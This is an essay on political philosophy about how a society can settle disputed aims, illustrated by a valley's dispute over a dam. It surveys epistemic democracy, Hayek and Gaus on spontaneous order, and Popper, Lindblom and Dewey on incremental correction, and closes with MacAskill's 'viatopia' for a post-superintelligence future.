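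Estlund thinks we already know some of the answers. He lists six "primary bads" that a government should avoid on any reasonable view: war, famine, economic collapse, political collapse, epidemic and genocide. If democracies are far better than random at avoiding these, he thinks we can infer that they are at least somewhat better than random on other matters. He argues that this would be a sensible test, but doesn't try to show that democracies pass it.

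Famine is the case that best supports his view. Even the largest famines usually affect only a small part of a country's population, so voters who cared only about themselves would have little reason to prevent one. A majority that does prevent famines has shown some concern for other people, and that concern could carry over to other decisions.

But the disasters are on the list because people agree about them. A council that keeps cholera out of the valley's wells shows that it can act on a value everyone shares, which tells us little about how it will choose between wheat and a wild gorge. Even the list involves disputed judgements, since Estlund doesn't count justified wars as failures and people disagree about which wars are justified. He concedes that a government could avoid all six disasters and still do terribly by the true standard of justice.

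He may not need more than this. He wants a procedure to be better than random overall, with the most important decisions counting most, and avoiding famine and genocide could be enough to meet that standard. But then the residents who wanted no dam would have to accept the dam partly because the same procedure is good at preventing famines.

**Track records on facts.** We can also check a procedure by looking at the factual claims behind its decisions. Suppose the valley's authority predicts how much salt irrigation will leave in the soil, how many fish will survive and what the turbines will earn. After five years anyone can see whether it was right. This check is worth doing because many bad decisions come from factual mistakes, and a procedure that keeps getting facts wrong will probably do badly at anything that depends on them. But two councils with equally good records on salt and fish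 could vote opposite ways on the dam, and we couldn't tell from those records which had made the better choice.

### Peter on good inquiry without an independent standard

If nobody can check a procedure's results against the right answers, perhaps the procedure can be justified without them. Peter (2008), in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, agrees with Estlund that democracy produces knowledge as well as settling disputes. But she thinks a decision is legitimate if the process that produced it was politically and epistemically fair, whether or not that process tends to reach a correct result that exists independently of it.

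One of her reasons is that an independent standard makes lasting disagreement look like a sign that somebody is wrong. She thinks continued disagreement can help people learn about things that nobody understands well yet. She quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that people need public discussion even to form an idea of what their needs are. In the valley, people might begin by arguing about megawatts and discover only through the argument that some of them care about the spring floods. Estlund thinks the discussion is useful because it helps them find the best plan, while Peter thinks it also helps them work out what the problem is.

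*The procedural epistemic value of deliberation*, a later article by Peter, argues that part of the value of discussion lies in mutual accountability. On this view, how two people respond to each other when they disagree matters in its own right, not only because it may make their beliefs more accurate.

Peter's view removes the problem of checking results, but it raises the question of why these conditions are the right ones for an inquiry. One answer is that people who listen to each other and respond to objections make fewer mistakes, but this brings back the independent standard, because a mistake has to be about something. Estlund argues similarly that if a procedure picks out the better reasons, something other than the procedure must make them better. The other answer is that people owe each other this kind of response. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how to treat people,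 and it puts Peter close to the first position. It can explain why a resident should respect the decision about the dam, but it gives her no reason to think the decision is good, which the second position was meant to provide.

### Monaghan on who bears the mistakes

Jake Monaghan (2022), in *The Limits of Instrumental Proceduralism*, accepts that a procedure can make its results legitimate by being reliable, but thinks Estlund requires far too little reliability. Monaghan's example is a barista who decides what each customer wants by tossing a coin, with heads for a cappuccino and tails for a latte. The customers all want lattes and, unknown to the barista, the coin lands on tails 50.01% of the time. The barista's beliefs come from a procedure that is better than random, but they are barely justified, if at all. Monaghan argues that a barely reliable government similarly has barely any legitimacy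 if legitimacy comes in degrees, and none if it requires some threshold of reliability.

Estlund would say that people sometimes have to live with the best procedure they have. He thinks we would still be wrong to break prisoners out or punish people ourselves even if trials were only moderately reliable. Monaghan responds that this changes the argument. It may be best for everyone to go along with a poor procedure, but then the reason to obey is the consequences of obeying rather than the procedure's reliability.

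Monaghan adds two requirements. The first is that a decision must not result from a predictable failure. A procedure can fail predictably when it is badly suited to a particular use or when people give it the wrong inputs. A referendum on a village's future might fail in both ways if most voters have never visited the village and the campaign was full of false claims about it. The second requirement is that a procedure's failures must not "fall disproportionately on certain people".

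This second requirement matters even for a procedure with a good overall record. In the example of the 100 votes, the majority was right 80% of the time. Suppose the 20 questions it got wrong were all about the village upstream. The procedure would then be almost always wrong about the villagers and almost always right about everyone else. The 80% average doesn't show this, so it gives the villagers little reason to trust the procedure.

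To apply either requirement, though, people have to be able to tell when a procedure has failed. They can easily see who keeps losing, but people can lose repeatedly without being wronged. Burglars, for example, lose in court more often than other people do, and this isn't a fault in the courts. If the villagers lose every vote about the river, they may be the victims of a shared prejudice, or they may keep asking for more than their share of the water, and their neighbours can't tell which from the vote counts alone.

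## Third position: general rules can order a society that has no common purpose

A vote on the dam, however fair or accurate, gives everyone in the valley the same plan. But people cooperate every day without a shared plan. A farmer sells wheat to a merchant she dislikes, who sells flour to bakers neither of them knows, and nobody has to agree on what the bread is for. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek (1982) argued that a whole society can work like this if its members follow general rules. In *What Might Democratic Self-Governance in a Complex Social World Look Like?*, the American philosopher Gerald Gaus (2019) added that nobody could steer a modern society to a common goal even if everyone shared it.

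### Hayek on rules without a purpose

People in an organisation such as an army work together because they serve the same ends. Hayek thought a market order was different, and named it a "catallaxy", from a Greek verb that meant both "to exchange" and "to change from enemy into friend". Two people who barter have to agree on what belongs to each of them and how it can change hands, but not on what the goods are for, and the more their needs differ, the more likely both are to gain. Hayek accepted the drawback that people sometimes help with projects they would hate if they knew about them, as a resident who loves the gorge might by selling lunch to the dam's surveyors.

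The rules that make this possible are those of property, contract and tort (the law of wrongs such as trespass and negligence), and most of them are prohibitions. Hayek distinguishes two kinds of rule, according to a summary of one of his papers by the London think tank IEA (1968). A *nomos* applies to everyone and serves no particular end, so people can use it to pursue their own purposes, drawing on knowledge their rulers don't have. A *thesis* applies to particular people or serves the rulers' ends. For example, "Nobody may take water that belongs to someone else" is a nomos, while "The authority shall release enough water in August to irrigate 5,000 hectares" is a thesis.

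A nomos protects people's possessions, but not what they are worth. Hayek imagined barbers who charge $3 in one city and $2 in another. If a barber from the second city starts offering haircuts in the first for $2.50, the local barbers lose income. Hayek thought it would still be unjust for them to keep the newcomer out, because they owe their own incomes partly to other people who put up with similar losses.

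Hayek's first reason for not letting an authority settle such matters was that the authority would have to rank people's purposes. He wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* that when a government decides how many pigs farmers should raise or how many buses should run, "somebody's views will have to decide whose interests are more important".

The second is that the authority wouldn't know enough. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, described the economic problem as one of using resources well "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin. Most people who use tin will never learn which of these happened, and they don't need to. They see that tin costs more, so they use less of it or switch to a substitute. The price of the substitute then rises, and the people who use it adjust in turn. Tens of thousands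 of people save tin although nobody has ordered them to.

### Trading the water

Tradable water rights would apply this to the valley. Suppose the valley already has a small reservoir, and the law divides its water into 1,000 units a year. Wheat farmers own 350 units, vegetable growers own 250 and the power company owns 400. A unit earns a wheat farmer $30, the power company $60 and a vegetable grower $90. At any price between $30 and $60, the wheat farmers gain by selling and the company gains by buying, so the company could end up with 750 units while the vegetable growers keep their 250. Then a power station outside the valley breaks down, and the company can earn $100 from each unit. It offers $95, and the vegetable growers sell too. They may not know why the price rose, and nobody has had to decide whether electricity matters more than vegetables.

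This is a procedure in the same sense as a referendum. Each unit's owner decides how to use it, based on what she knows about her own land and the current price, and she can change her mind at the next sale. A minority that loses a referendum on how to use the reservoir may get nothing, but under this procedure an angling club can buy 20 units and release them in April for the fish, without persuading anyone else that fish matter.

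It works because water can be divided into units. A new dam, however, either floods the gorge or doesn't. If one person owned the gorge, she could refuse to sell, but then whether everyone else kept the gorge would depend on her. If the people who loved it tried to buy it together, each could hope to enjoy it while the others paid, so they would probably raise less than it was worth to them. Hayek accepted that governments should use taxes to provide some goods of this kind, but the residents would still need some other way to decide whether the gorge was one of those goods.

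### Gaus on why nobody can guide a complex society

Hayek's case so far does not rule out a government that sets a few large goals and uses markets to reach them. Gaus argues that this fails as well. To guide a society, a government has to know what state the society is in, judge that another state would be better, and act in a way that reliably makes that state more likely. Gaus thinks modern societies are too complex for any government to do this, whether it is a democracy or a committee of experts.

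One source of complexity is that people react to one another. Alf's decision affects Betty's, hers affects Charlie's, and his affects Alf's next one. Negative feedback dampens a change. If many farmers plant vegetables, the price falls and the next farmer sticks with wheat. Positive feedback reinforces a change. If enough farmers plant vegetables, somebody opens a packing plant, and vegetables become more attractive to the rest. The valley could then settle into growing mostly wheat or mostly vegetables, depending on what a few farmers happened to do first. Economists call this path dependence. Gaus uses the example of clocks. In the fifteenth century some ran anticlockwise, including one in the cathedral in Florence. Once most people used clockwise clocks, everyone else had a reason to use them too.

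Rules also affect one another. The effects of a strict ban on squatting in cities depend on the zoning laws, the care available for homeless people and the number of places in mental health facilities, so nobody can judge the ban's value without knowing the other rules and services in place.

Gaus combines these points by imagining 24 sets of institutions in a row, each slightly different from its neighbours. The height of each set shows how well it serves some goal everyone has agreed on, such as welfare. If the heights form a single smooth hill, the government can steer easily by making small changes until things stop improving. But if every rule affects every other, the landscape is "rugged", and in the extreme case we can't predict the height of one set from the height of the one before it. A move from the ninth set to the tenth might make people much better off, while one more step to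 the eleventh might be a disaster.

If the heights are completely random, a set in the middle of the row has a one-in-three chance of being higher than both its neighbours, so the row will have about eight peaks on average. A government that kept every change that helped and reversed every change that hurt would stop at the first peak it reached. Ten separate yes-or-no rules can be combined in 1,024 ways. Each combination has ten neighbours that differ by one rule, and a one-in-eleven chance of being higher than all of them, so there would be about 93 peaks on average.

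The government may not know whether a change has helped. Jack Knight and James Johnson defend a democracy that monitors its institutions, gathers complaints and experiments with reforms. Gaus thinks theirs is the best case for central self-government, but he doubts that complaints are a good guide. People may complain about a rule without realising that it prevents a worse problem, just as the arch support that makes a shoe pinch may be preventing crippling backache. People also adapt when the government changes a rule, so conditions are different by the time it makes its next change.

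Gaus considers two solutions. One is to reform a society in parts. People can improve one group of rules separately if it has little effect on the rest, and Herbert Simon thought this must be true of systems that evolve. Gaus agrees that this sometimes works. But the rules within a part may be just as interdependent, and human systems tend to become more so as people improve them. The first jet engine, for example, had one moving part, and current ones have more than 22,000.

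The other option is to learn from experiments, which appeals to defenders of small steps such as Karl Popper and Charles Lindblom. Gaus replies that even a perfect randomised trial shows only what happened in one place, under one set of background rules. He quotes Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie, who warn that a trial shows a policy "worked *there*", when people want to know whether it will work where they are.

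How much this proves depends on how rugged real societies are. The random landscape is a limiting case, and Gaus gives no measurement showing that any actual society is near it. He also thinks people's habit of copying their successful neighbours keeps real societies away from chaos. Governments do sometimes achieve their aims, as when countries took lead out of petrol and the lead in people's blood fell. Gaus can accept this, because he allows that a government which cares about only one thing may have enough control over it. But he denies that a government can look after many things at once and move the whole society towards justice or welfare. His argument is therefore stronger against a national plan than against a river authority with one clear aim.

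### Deciding is not the same as governing

This claim differs from Waldron's. Waldron asked who should decide when people disagree, and Gaus can accept his answer. A legislature can reliably change the law, but it doesn't follow that it can reliably change how people end up living. Gaus finds a similar conclusion in the work of the political theorist Jon Elster, who advises making the decision procedure as fair and unbiased as possible and then letting "the chips fall where they may". Gaus thinks this gives up on governing a society and settles for making fair decisions in it.

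Philosophers since Rawls have worried that disagreement stops citizens from shaping their institutions together, and some, including Waldron, have offered procedures for managing it. In *Fellow Strangers*, a doctoral thesis that draws on Hayek, Pourvand (2019) thinks ignorance is the bigger obstacle. To carry out a plan together, people have to know how each person's part fits with everyone else's, which is possible for a few neighbours repairing a bridge but not for millions of strangers.

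Suppose everyone in the valley agreed that the river should make their grandchildren as prosperous as possible. They would no longer need to vote on the river's purpose, but they still wouldn't know which laws would achieve it, and they would probably disagree about that. In *The Complexity of a Diverse Moral Order*, Gaus (2018) divides a moral outlook into six elements, including a person's values, her way of classifying things and her predictions. If each element had ten reasonable positions that people could combine freely, there would be a million reasonable outlooks. If everyone agreed on values, 100,000 would remain.

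### Many centres of decision

Gaus recommends replacing central steering with what Elinor and Vincent Ostrom called polycentric governance. Lewis and Aligica, in *The Ostroms on Self-Governance*, quote Vincent Ostrom's definition of a polycentric political system as one with "many centres of decision-making" that are formally independent. The centres can overlap and vary in size, from a private association to a national government. Elinor Ostrom won the 2009 Nobel Prize in economics for work on self-governance, including studies of how people who share a resource can prevent its overuse by making their own rules. If the constitution leaves them free to do this, they can try out rules and learn which suit local conditions.

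Gaus thinks such groups succeed because they simplify the problem. Suppose irrigation is leaving salt in the valley's fields. The farmers all see this as a problem, and they agree on a range of plausible remedies, such as digging drains, changing crops or using less water. They think almost any of these would be better than doing nothing, and if the problem is pressing, they will also put up with many side effects. Their other disagreements then matter less, and their different skills help them find a solution. The group should be just large enough to include the people who have the problem and whose help is needed to solve it, which could mean a neighbourhood or the whole world, depending on the problem.

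The dam doesn't meet these conditions, because the residents who want no dam don't think that almost any dam would be better than leaving the river alone. Polycentric governance works best where people already agree on a goal, so Gaus in effect replaces one common purpose with many smaller ones. That may be a good trade, since people can agree more easily about salt than about what a society is for. But it does little to resolve the dispute over the dam, which is the one the valley most needs to settle.

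Groups also cause trouble for each other. If the farmers drain their salt into the river, the people downstream have to deal with it. As Gaus puts it, "your solution is often simply part of my problem". A society therefore needs general rules about who may do what. Gaus follows Hayek in calling these rules purpose-independent, because nobody knows what kind of society they will produce. He imagines three societies that all obey a norm against using religious arguments in politics, but end up with very different relations between citizens. In one, religious people withdraw from public life. In another, they stay active, with some misgivings. In the third, secular people become more contemptuous of religion.

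Gaus thinks theory helps a little in choosing such rules. For example, he argues that a list of prohibitions leaves people more room to innovate than a list of permissions. Beyond that, people have to rely on moral conviction. A democracy can ban racial discrimination because its citizens think discrimination is wrong in itself, without claiming to know how the ban will affect society as a whole.

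Hayek could be more confident about inherited rules because he thought groups with better rules had prospered and either displaced the others or been copied by them. Gaus finds this plausible for the end of the last ice age, when life was precarious and whole groups could die out. But most societies today are rich enough to survive with bad rules. People can even get stuck following a norm they all dislike. Gaus concludes that large parts of a society's moral framework may be "causing more problems than they solve".

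### What *The Open Society and Its Complexities* adds

Gaus finished his last book, *The Open Society and Its Complexities* (2021), shortly before he died in 2020. An "open society" is roughly one whose central rules don't direct people towards a single end. An essay from the Niskanen Center explains how the book answers three of Hayek's worries: that human nature is unsuited to such a society, that nobody can justify it, and that nobody can govern it.

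Gaus argues that people evolved to resent being bossed around more than having less than others. An open society can satisfy their wish not to be bossed around, although it frustrates their wish for a shared purpose.

The larger change is in how rules are justified, because the 2019 article had left people with rules that might not deserve their support. In the book, people choose rules one by one and keep adjusting to each other. Each weighs how much she likes a rule against how much she wants to share one with her neighbours. Suppose residents are divided between two dates for opening the fishing season. If everyone feels equally strongly, they may stay divided. But if some hardly care, those residents will switch to the more popular date, which gives people who care a little more a reason to follow. Gaus's computer model suggests that for this reason a diverse population can sometimes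 reach more agreement than a uniform one. He offered the model as a proof of concept, not as a description of a real society.

Gaus still denies that anyone can steer a whole society, but he now gives every level a role in governing. Local groups solve problems, middle-level bodies notice what succeeds and pass it on, and markets and democracy spread local discoveries more widely. This view is more optimistic than the 2019 article's, and it isn't obvious that the optimism is justified. If a policy that worked in one place may fail in another, middle-level bodies can do little more than pass on ideas worth trying.

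### Who can pay, and who owned the water first

The highest bidder for a unit of water isn't necessarily the person who needs it most. A farmer with an income of $20,000 might bid a tenth of it, $2,000, to save her orchard. A hotel owner with an income of $1 million might outbid her by offering one per cent of it, $10,000, to keep a lawn green.

Hayek discusses a version of this objection. Critics say that using prices to show that the market serves people well is circular, because prices depend on incomes and incomes depend on the market. Some conclude that we need another scale of values to judge the market. Hayek replies that this wrongly treats the market as an organisation with one set of ends. He thinks policy should aim to improve, in the long run, the chances that anyone picked at random will achieve her own ends, whatever they are. He adds that a rich enough society can also protect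 people, outside the market, from severe deprivation.

This answers the charge of circularity, but only because Hayek gives up any claim that the water goes where it matters most. It also relies on its own view of what makes a society good, which is that the chances of a person picked at random should be as good as possible. Someone who thinks rivers matter for their own sake could reject that view.

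A second difficulty is that people have to own water before they can trade it, and the choice of first owners may affect how the water is used as well as who gets rich. Suppose a gorge's defenders could raise $2 million to save it but wouldn't accept less than $10 million to give it up, and a dam there is worth $5 million to its builders. If the builders start with the right to build, the defenders can't afford to buy them out, and the dam goes ahead. If the defenders start with the right to stop it, the builders won't pay enough, and the gorge survives. People have the same wishes and trade freely in both cases, so the initial assignment of rights determines whether the dam is built.

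Hayek thought people should usually treat existing holdings as the result of past accidents and efforts, and correct them only where an injustice is clear and recent. According to Econlib's *F.A. Hayek*, he also thought legislators might have to step in when inherited law had come to favour a ruling elite. His advice about existing holdings makes sense for farms that families have planned their lives around. It is less useful where nobody yet owns the water, because somebody must choose between equal shares, an auction and rights based on past use.

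Hayek suggests a test that could help. He says the best society is the one in which we would place our children if we knew a lottery would decide their position. Few people would choose a landed aristocracy, since their children would more likely be labourers than lords. He doubts that many would choose strict equality either. The test might support a fairly even division of water. But Rawls imagined people choosing under similar ignorance and concluded that they would give priority to the worst-off, so imagining a lottery doesn't settle which risks people should take with their children's lives.

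### What counts as working

Defenders of this position often say that an order "works" or is "functional", but these words need a standard too. Econlib's *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order* recounts that the Austrian economist Carl Menger, an earlier writer in the same tradition, judged laws by their usefulness and thought that laws nobody had designed were often harmful. Gaus uses a looser test, taking great conflict, little cooperation and mass emigration as signs that a society is dysfunctional. Almost everyone can accept this test, as with Estlund's list of disasters. But a valley could pass it with or without a dam, and could pass while treating a small village badly, as long as the villagers were too weak to fight and too poor to leave.

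The 2021 book seems to offer something better, since it requires that everyone can accept the rules. The political philosopher Robert Goodin (2023), in a review also titled *The Open Society and Its Complexities*, points out that Gaus treats this as a condition for a stable society, not as a moral ideal, and explicitly says nothing there about moral ideals. Goodin asks whether the open society, which the book never formally defines, is a goal or an inevitable outcome. It can't be inevitable, because Gaus accepts that societies can settle into several different stable states, and if it is a goal, he needs to give a moral argument for it.

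Goodin also doubts that the order would hold together. Gaus relies on people being "strong reciprocators", who return cooperation and punish cheats even when doing so leaves them worse off. Experiments have found this behaviour in many societies but not all. Gaus mostly explains it as a norm that each generation learns from the last, and a society can lose such a norm within a generation. Goodin objects that the explanation is circular, because Gaus relies on people's cooperative norms to keep the learning going, and those norms are what he was trying to explain.

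Goodin's most serious objection is that people who cooperate for their own advantage have no reason to include anyone they can neither gain from nor fear, so the strong may form a club and exclude the weak. He calls this "clubbish justice". In the valley, the upstream villagers could be among those excluded. Gaus wrote that a democracy has to secure the equality and fairness on which large-scale cooperation depends. But he also wanted rules that everyone could accept, and Goodin isn't sure these would amount to much more than property, contract and tort law. Under those laws alone, the villagers would be safe only if somebody had already given them a right to their land.

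## Fourth position: aims can be found and corrected along the way

People who hold the fourth position think a society can start with rough aims, act on them, and use the results to correct the aims as well as the methods. In a referendum the residents vote for what they already want, and in a water market they bid for it, but some have only a rough idea of what they want and others may be mistaken. A farmer who has always wanted irrigation might get it and find that he misses the old meadows, and a neighbour who fought the dam might grow fond of the lake.

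### Popper on evils and rulers

The Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) partly to attack the idea that a government should design an ideal society and then build it, which he called Utopian engineering. He argued that people have no rational method for settling what the ideal is, so those who disagree about it end up using force. Rebuilding a society also takes decades, and in the meantime the rulers have to ignore many complaints, including those that would have shown them the plan was going wrong. By the time the rulers finish, people may no longer want the original ideal.

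Popper recommended "piecemeal engineering", in which a government looks for the worst and most urgent evils and fights them by changing one institution at a time, such as unemployment insurance or the schools. If a reform fails, it does limited damage and the government can adjust it. Popper also thought people could agree about evils far more easily than about an ideal. Similarly, he thought philosophers since Plato should have asked how to stop bad or incompetent rulers from doing too much harm, instead of asking who should rule. His answer was democracy, by which he meant a system in which people can remove their government without bloodshed.

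In the valley, Popper would probably start with any village where floods drown people or the wells carry disease. Like Estlund's list of disasters, this advice works because nearly everyone already agrees that these things are bad. It helps less with the gorge, where the farmers think drought is the evil and other residents think the dam is. They would have to settle that dispute before they could rank the two by urgency. Popper's method is also better at correcting reforms than at correcting aims. Voters may dismiss a government because they think it failed to reduce flooding or because they no longer care about flooding, and the election result doesn't show which.

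### Lindblom on agreeing without a shared reason

Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, thought officials could make progress even when people's aims conflict. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), he described the method that textbooks recommended, in which an official ranks every relevant value, lists every possible policy, and picks the one that achieves the most. Lindblom thought nobody could do this for a complicated problem. In practice, he wrote, officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the current one, choose one, and come back to the problem later.

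One of Lindblom's examples is an official who has to move tenants out of condemned buildings. The official wants to empty the buildings promptly, find the tenants decent homes and avoid friction with the neighbourhoods that will receive them. He can't say in general which of these matters most, but he can choose between a plan that would empty the buildings a month sooner and one that would keep more families near their jobs. Lindblom thought that by making this choice, the official also works out how much he values each aim in this case.

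Groups can do something similar. Liberals and conservatives in the US Congress agreed to extend old-age insurance without needing a common purpose. According to Lindblom, the liberals wanted a stronger welfare state and the conservatives wanted to weaken unions' demands for private pensions. He thought that agreement on a policy was often the only practical test of whether it was good. In the valley, everyone might support releasing some water from the small reservoir each April. The anglers would want it for the fish, the farmers to wash salt out of the lower fields, and the power company because the reservoir would otherwise overflow.

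But agreement among the people who take part is weak evidence that a policy is good for anyone else. Lindblom relied on every important interest having a "watchdog", meaning some agency or group that would speak up for it, and the upstream villagers may not have one. In *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979), he conceded that this kind of mutual adjustment was weak or absent on the largest questions, such as the distribution of wealth and the powers of corporations. He had also accepted from the start that officials who consider only small changes can miss excellent policies. (Gaus's rugged landscape is a general version of this problem.)

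### Dewey on learning what to want

Lindblom's official finds out what he values by choosing. The American philosopher John Dewey put more weight on what people learn afterwards. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he retold a story by the essayist Charles Lamb about a house that burns down with pigs inside. People burn their fingers touching the pigs, lick their fingers, and discover roast pork. After that, they build houses and burn them down whenever they want roast pork. Dewey argued that this is absurd because people judge an aim together with what it takes to achieve it and what else results. If roast pork had a fixed value that didn't depend on how people got it, there would be nothing absurd about burning down houses for it.

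So Dewey treated an aim as something like a hypothesis, which people test by acting on it and living with the results. Suppose the residents want more wheat and build a low weir to irrigate the fields. The wheat does well, but the weir holds back silt that the spring floods used to leave on the meadows downstream, and the residents find that they had enjoyed those meadows more than they realised. The weir is still a good way to grow wheat, but they have learned that they wanted wheat less than they thought, or wanted it only if they could keep the meadows too.

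Dewey wanted governments to treat policies the same way. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he compared citizens to people wearing a shoe, who know best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. Gaus's reply about the arch support applies here, because people who feel the pinch may not know what the shoe is doing for them. Dewey could accept this, since he wanted people to investigate the cause of a complaint before acting on it.

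Dewey has a harder time distinguishing learning from getting used to things. Twenty years after a dam is built, few residents will remember the floods clearly, and most may say they are content. They may have discovered that the floods didn't matter, or they may have lost something valuable and stopped noticing. Dewey would want them to compare the two ways of life with a full understanding of each, but many would have grown up with only one.

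In *Reconstruction in Philosophy* (1920), Dewey wrote that "growth itself is the only moral 'end'". He meant roughly that a change is good if it leaves people better able to keep learning and developing. This gives him a way to tell improvement from drift. It is also a substantive account of values, although a thin one, and a farmer who wants his grandchildren to live exactly as he does could reject it.

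### Sabel and Zeitlin's cycle

Dewey left the design of suitable institutions fairly open. Two later American scholars, Sabel and Zeitlin (2007), in *Learning from Difference*, thought the European Union had already built some, in fields from drug approval to rail safety. They call the pattern experimentalist governance, and it has four steps:

1. National governments and EU institutions jointly set broad goals, such as full employment or "good water status", and choose ways to measure progress.
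2. National ministries, regulators and the groups they work with pursue the goals however they see fit.
3. In return for this freedom, they report regularly on their results, and their peers compare these with the results of others who tried different means.
4. The participants revise the goals, the measures and the decision procedures, and bring in new people whose views now seem indispensable.

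The participants treat any agreement as provisional, and they spend at least as much time exploring their differences as trying to overcome them. In *Experimentalist Governance*, Sabel and Zeitlin (2012) say they think this approach suits problems where nobody, including the authority at the top, reliably knows what to do. They add that it particularly suits international problems, where no sovereign has the authority to set common goals "even in theory".

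Governments and companies might prefer to stall, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, sometimes threatens them with something worse. At the Florence Electricity Forum, where regulators and companies were working out rules for trading power across borders, the Commission periodically threatened to use its powers under competition law. Competition law is too blunt to produce good rules for an electricity market, and Sabel and Zeitlin think that is why the threat worked, since everyone feared the result more than a compromise.

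### Were the goals revised, or only the methods?

One of their main examples, the EU's Water Framework Directive, is close to the valley's problem. Adopted in 2000, it replaced seven narrower laws from the 1970s and required member states to achieve good status in their waters by 2015. For the ecology of rivers and lakes, good status means only a slight departure from undisturbed conditions. But the Directive left for later much of the work of measuring that departure and deciding how much was acceptable.

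In May 2001 the national officials in charge of water policy set up a forum to do that work, although the Directive had not mentioned one. Its working groups write guidance on indicators and thresholds and treat the guidance as "living documents". The forum also reviews its own organisation every two years, and by 2007 these reviews had changed its structure.

Most of this revision was to methods, since the indicators, guidance and committees changed but good status remained the goal. But when a working group decides how far a river's fish population can decline before the river loses its good status, it also decides part of what "good" means. So the participants helped specify a goal that legislators had left vague.

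Sabel and Zeitlin give a similar second example. The EU has required environmental impact assessments for certain projects since 1985. After reviews of how this was working, it amended the law to make developers report the main alternatives they had studied and to let the public take part earlier. The amendments were substantial, but they changed how people decide about a project, not the aim of taking the environment into account.

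Governments did lower their ambitions for water, but they did so through exemptions in the Directive that let them postpone good status or accept something less. Boeuf, Fritsch and Martin-Ortega (2016), in *Undermining European environmental policy goals?*, traced this partly to the original negotiations. The Council, which represents national governments, wanted an aspirational text, while the European Parliament wanted binding and measurable changes. According to Boeuf and colleagues, the two never fully resolved this disagreement, so under the final text states "shall protect, enhance and restore" their waters, but only "with the aim of achieving" the objectives. They also found that governments often made decisions about implementation on pragmatic grounds. Boeuf, Fritsch and Martin-Ortega (2018), in *Justifying exemptions through policy appraisal*, add that because the exemption clauses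 are ambiguous, countries differ both in their ambition and in how they justify exemptions.

Under one of the exemptions, a government can allow a new dam to damage a river's status if, among other conditions, the project serves an overriding public interest or its benefits outweigh those of protecting the river. Residents who couldn't agree on what their river was for would therefore have the same argument again over whether the dam qualified.

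The results so far are poor. According to the European Environment Agency's *Ecological status of surface waters in Europe*, only 39.6% of surface waters had good ecological status in 2021, six years after the original deadline, and governments now have until 2027. A figure like this ought to prompt a revision, but it isn't enough to determine which one. Governments may need to try harder, or Europeans may want clean rivers less than they thought, now that they have seen the cost.

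In December 2025 the Commission announced that it would revise the Directive itself. Living Rivers Europe (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, predicted that this would weaken the rules, and noted that nearly 200,000 people had written to oppose environmental rollbacks in an earlier consultation. In September 2026 several groups complained to the EU's Ombudswoman that the Commission had decided on the overhaul without gathering the relevant evidence, according to Wetlands International Europe's *Our complaint to the Ombudswoman* (2026). These accounts come from opponents, but if they are right, the Commission reopened the goals without properly using the reporting and review that should have come first.

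This would fit a criticism by Behagel and Arts, who studied the Directive in the Netherlands in *Democratic governance and political rationalities* (2013). They think that experimentalist governance, as a way of understanding the EU, carries normative assumptions and undervalues politics. A government may learn from peer review that its neighbour has cleaner rivers and still care more about its farmers.

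### Rittel and Webber on trials that cannot be undone

A society can correct its aims by trial and error only if it can recognise when a trial has failed and try something else. Horst Rittel, a design theorist, and Melvin Webber, a city planner, doubted that it could do either. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), they called problems of social policy "wicked", unlike "tame" problems such as finding checkmate in five moves, where anyone who knows the rules can check the solution. People judge the solution to a wicked problem by their own interests and values, and its consequences keep spreading for years. A dam, for example, might raise incomes for a generation and then fill with silt. There is therefore no point at which everyone can see whether the solution worked.

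Even describing the problem involves taking a side. Someone who says the valley has a water shortage is already thinking about storage, while someone else might say it has too many crops that need a lot of water.

Trials also leave lasting effects. Rittel and Webber gave the example of a freeway, which planners can't build as an experiment and then easily correct if it works badly. They contrasted planners with scientists as Popper described them, who offer hypotheses for others to refute and aren't blamed if those turn out to be wrong. A planner, they wrote, "has no right to be wrong", because people have to live with the consequences.

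Popper would have advised the planner to take smaller steps. Rittel and Webber thought small steps could make things worse. If an office computerises a clumsy process, for example, it saves money but makes the process harder to replace. In the valley, each new irrigation canal would give more farmers a reason to oppose removing the weir.

Still, some trials are much easier to reverse than others, and residents can learn a lot from the easier ones. They could release a flood from the small reservoir each spring for five years and see how the fish, the meadows and their own opinions changed. But they wouldn't learn how they would feel about a drowned gorge. Trying reversible options first also favours the residents who want no dam, and some of its effects may be irreversible, since a farmer could go bankrupt during the five years.

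### MacAskill's viatopia

The philosopher William MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, thinks humanity may soon face choices like this about its whole future. Many of the world's biggest companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in every domain. He expects some decisions during the transition to superintelligence to have effects that could last indefinitely. If so, people can't try one future and then switch to another. He also doesn't think they know enough to choose a final destination.

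MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", a halfway stage at which society is on track for a near-best future even though nobody yet knows what that future would be. He compares this to lost travellers who don't know where they should end up, but climb to higher ground because they will be better able to work it out from there. The idea generalises an earlier one that he and the philosopher Toby Ord promoted, the "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then debate what kind of society would be best. He no longer wants to specify that this must take a long time, because superintelligent AI could do an enormous amount of thinking in a few years.

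More precisely, he defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible" outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If that outcome is worth 100, a society with a 60% chance of reaching 90, and otherwise a future worth nothing, has an expected value of 0.6 × 90 = 54, so it qualifies. A society certain to reach 55 also qualifies, though one certain to reach 45 doesn't. This is odd, because the definition is meant to describe being on track for a near-best future, and a society certain to reach 55 will never come near the best.

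The definition also requires a scale on which people can compare whole futures. For those who reject numerical values, MacAskill offers an alternative definition, in which a viatopia is very likely to lead to a near-best outcome and very unlikely to lead to a terrible one. This still requires some idea of which outcomes are near-best. The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* draws on Popper and John Stuart Mill to argue that no theorist can work this out, because people discover what is worth wanting by living in different ways and arguing about it. The paper criticizes a different proposal of MacAskill's, a formula for valuing variety among lives. The criticism applies less to viatopia, which leaves later people to work out the destination. But MacAskill writes as if there is a best future for them to find, whereas Dewey thought inquiry would keep producing new aims.

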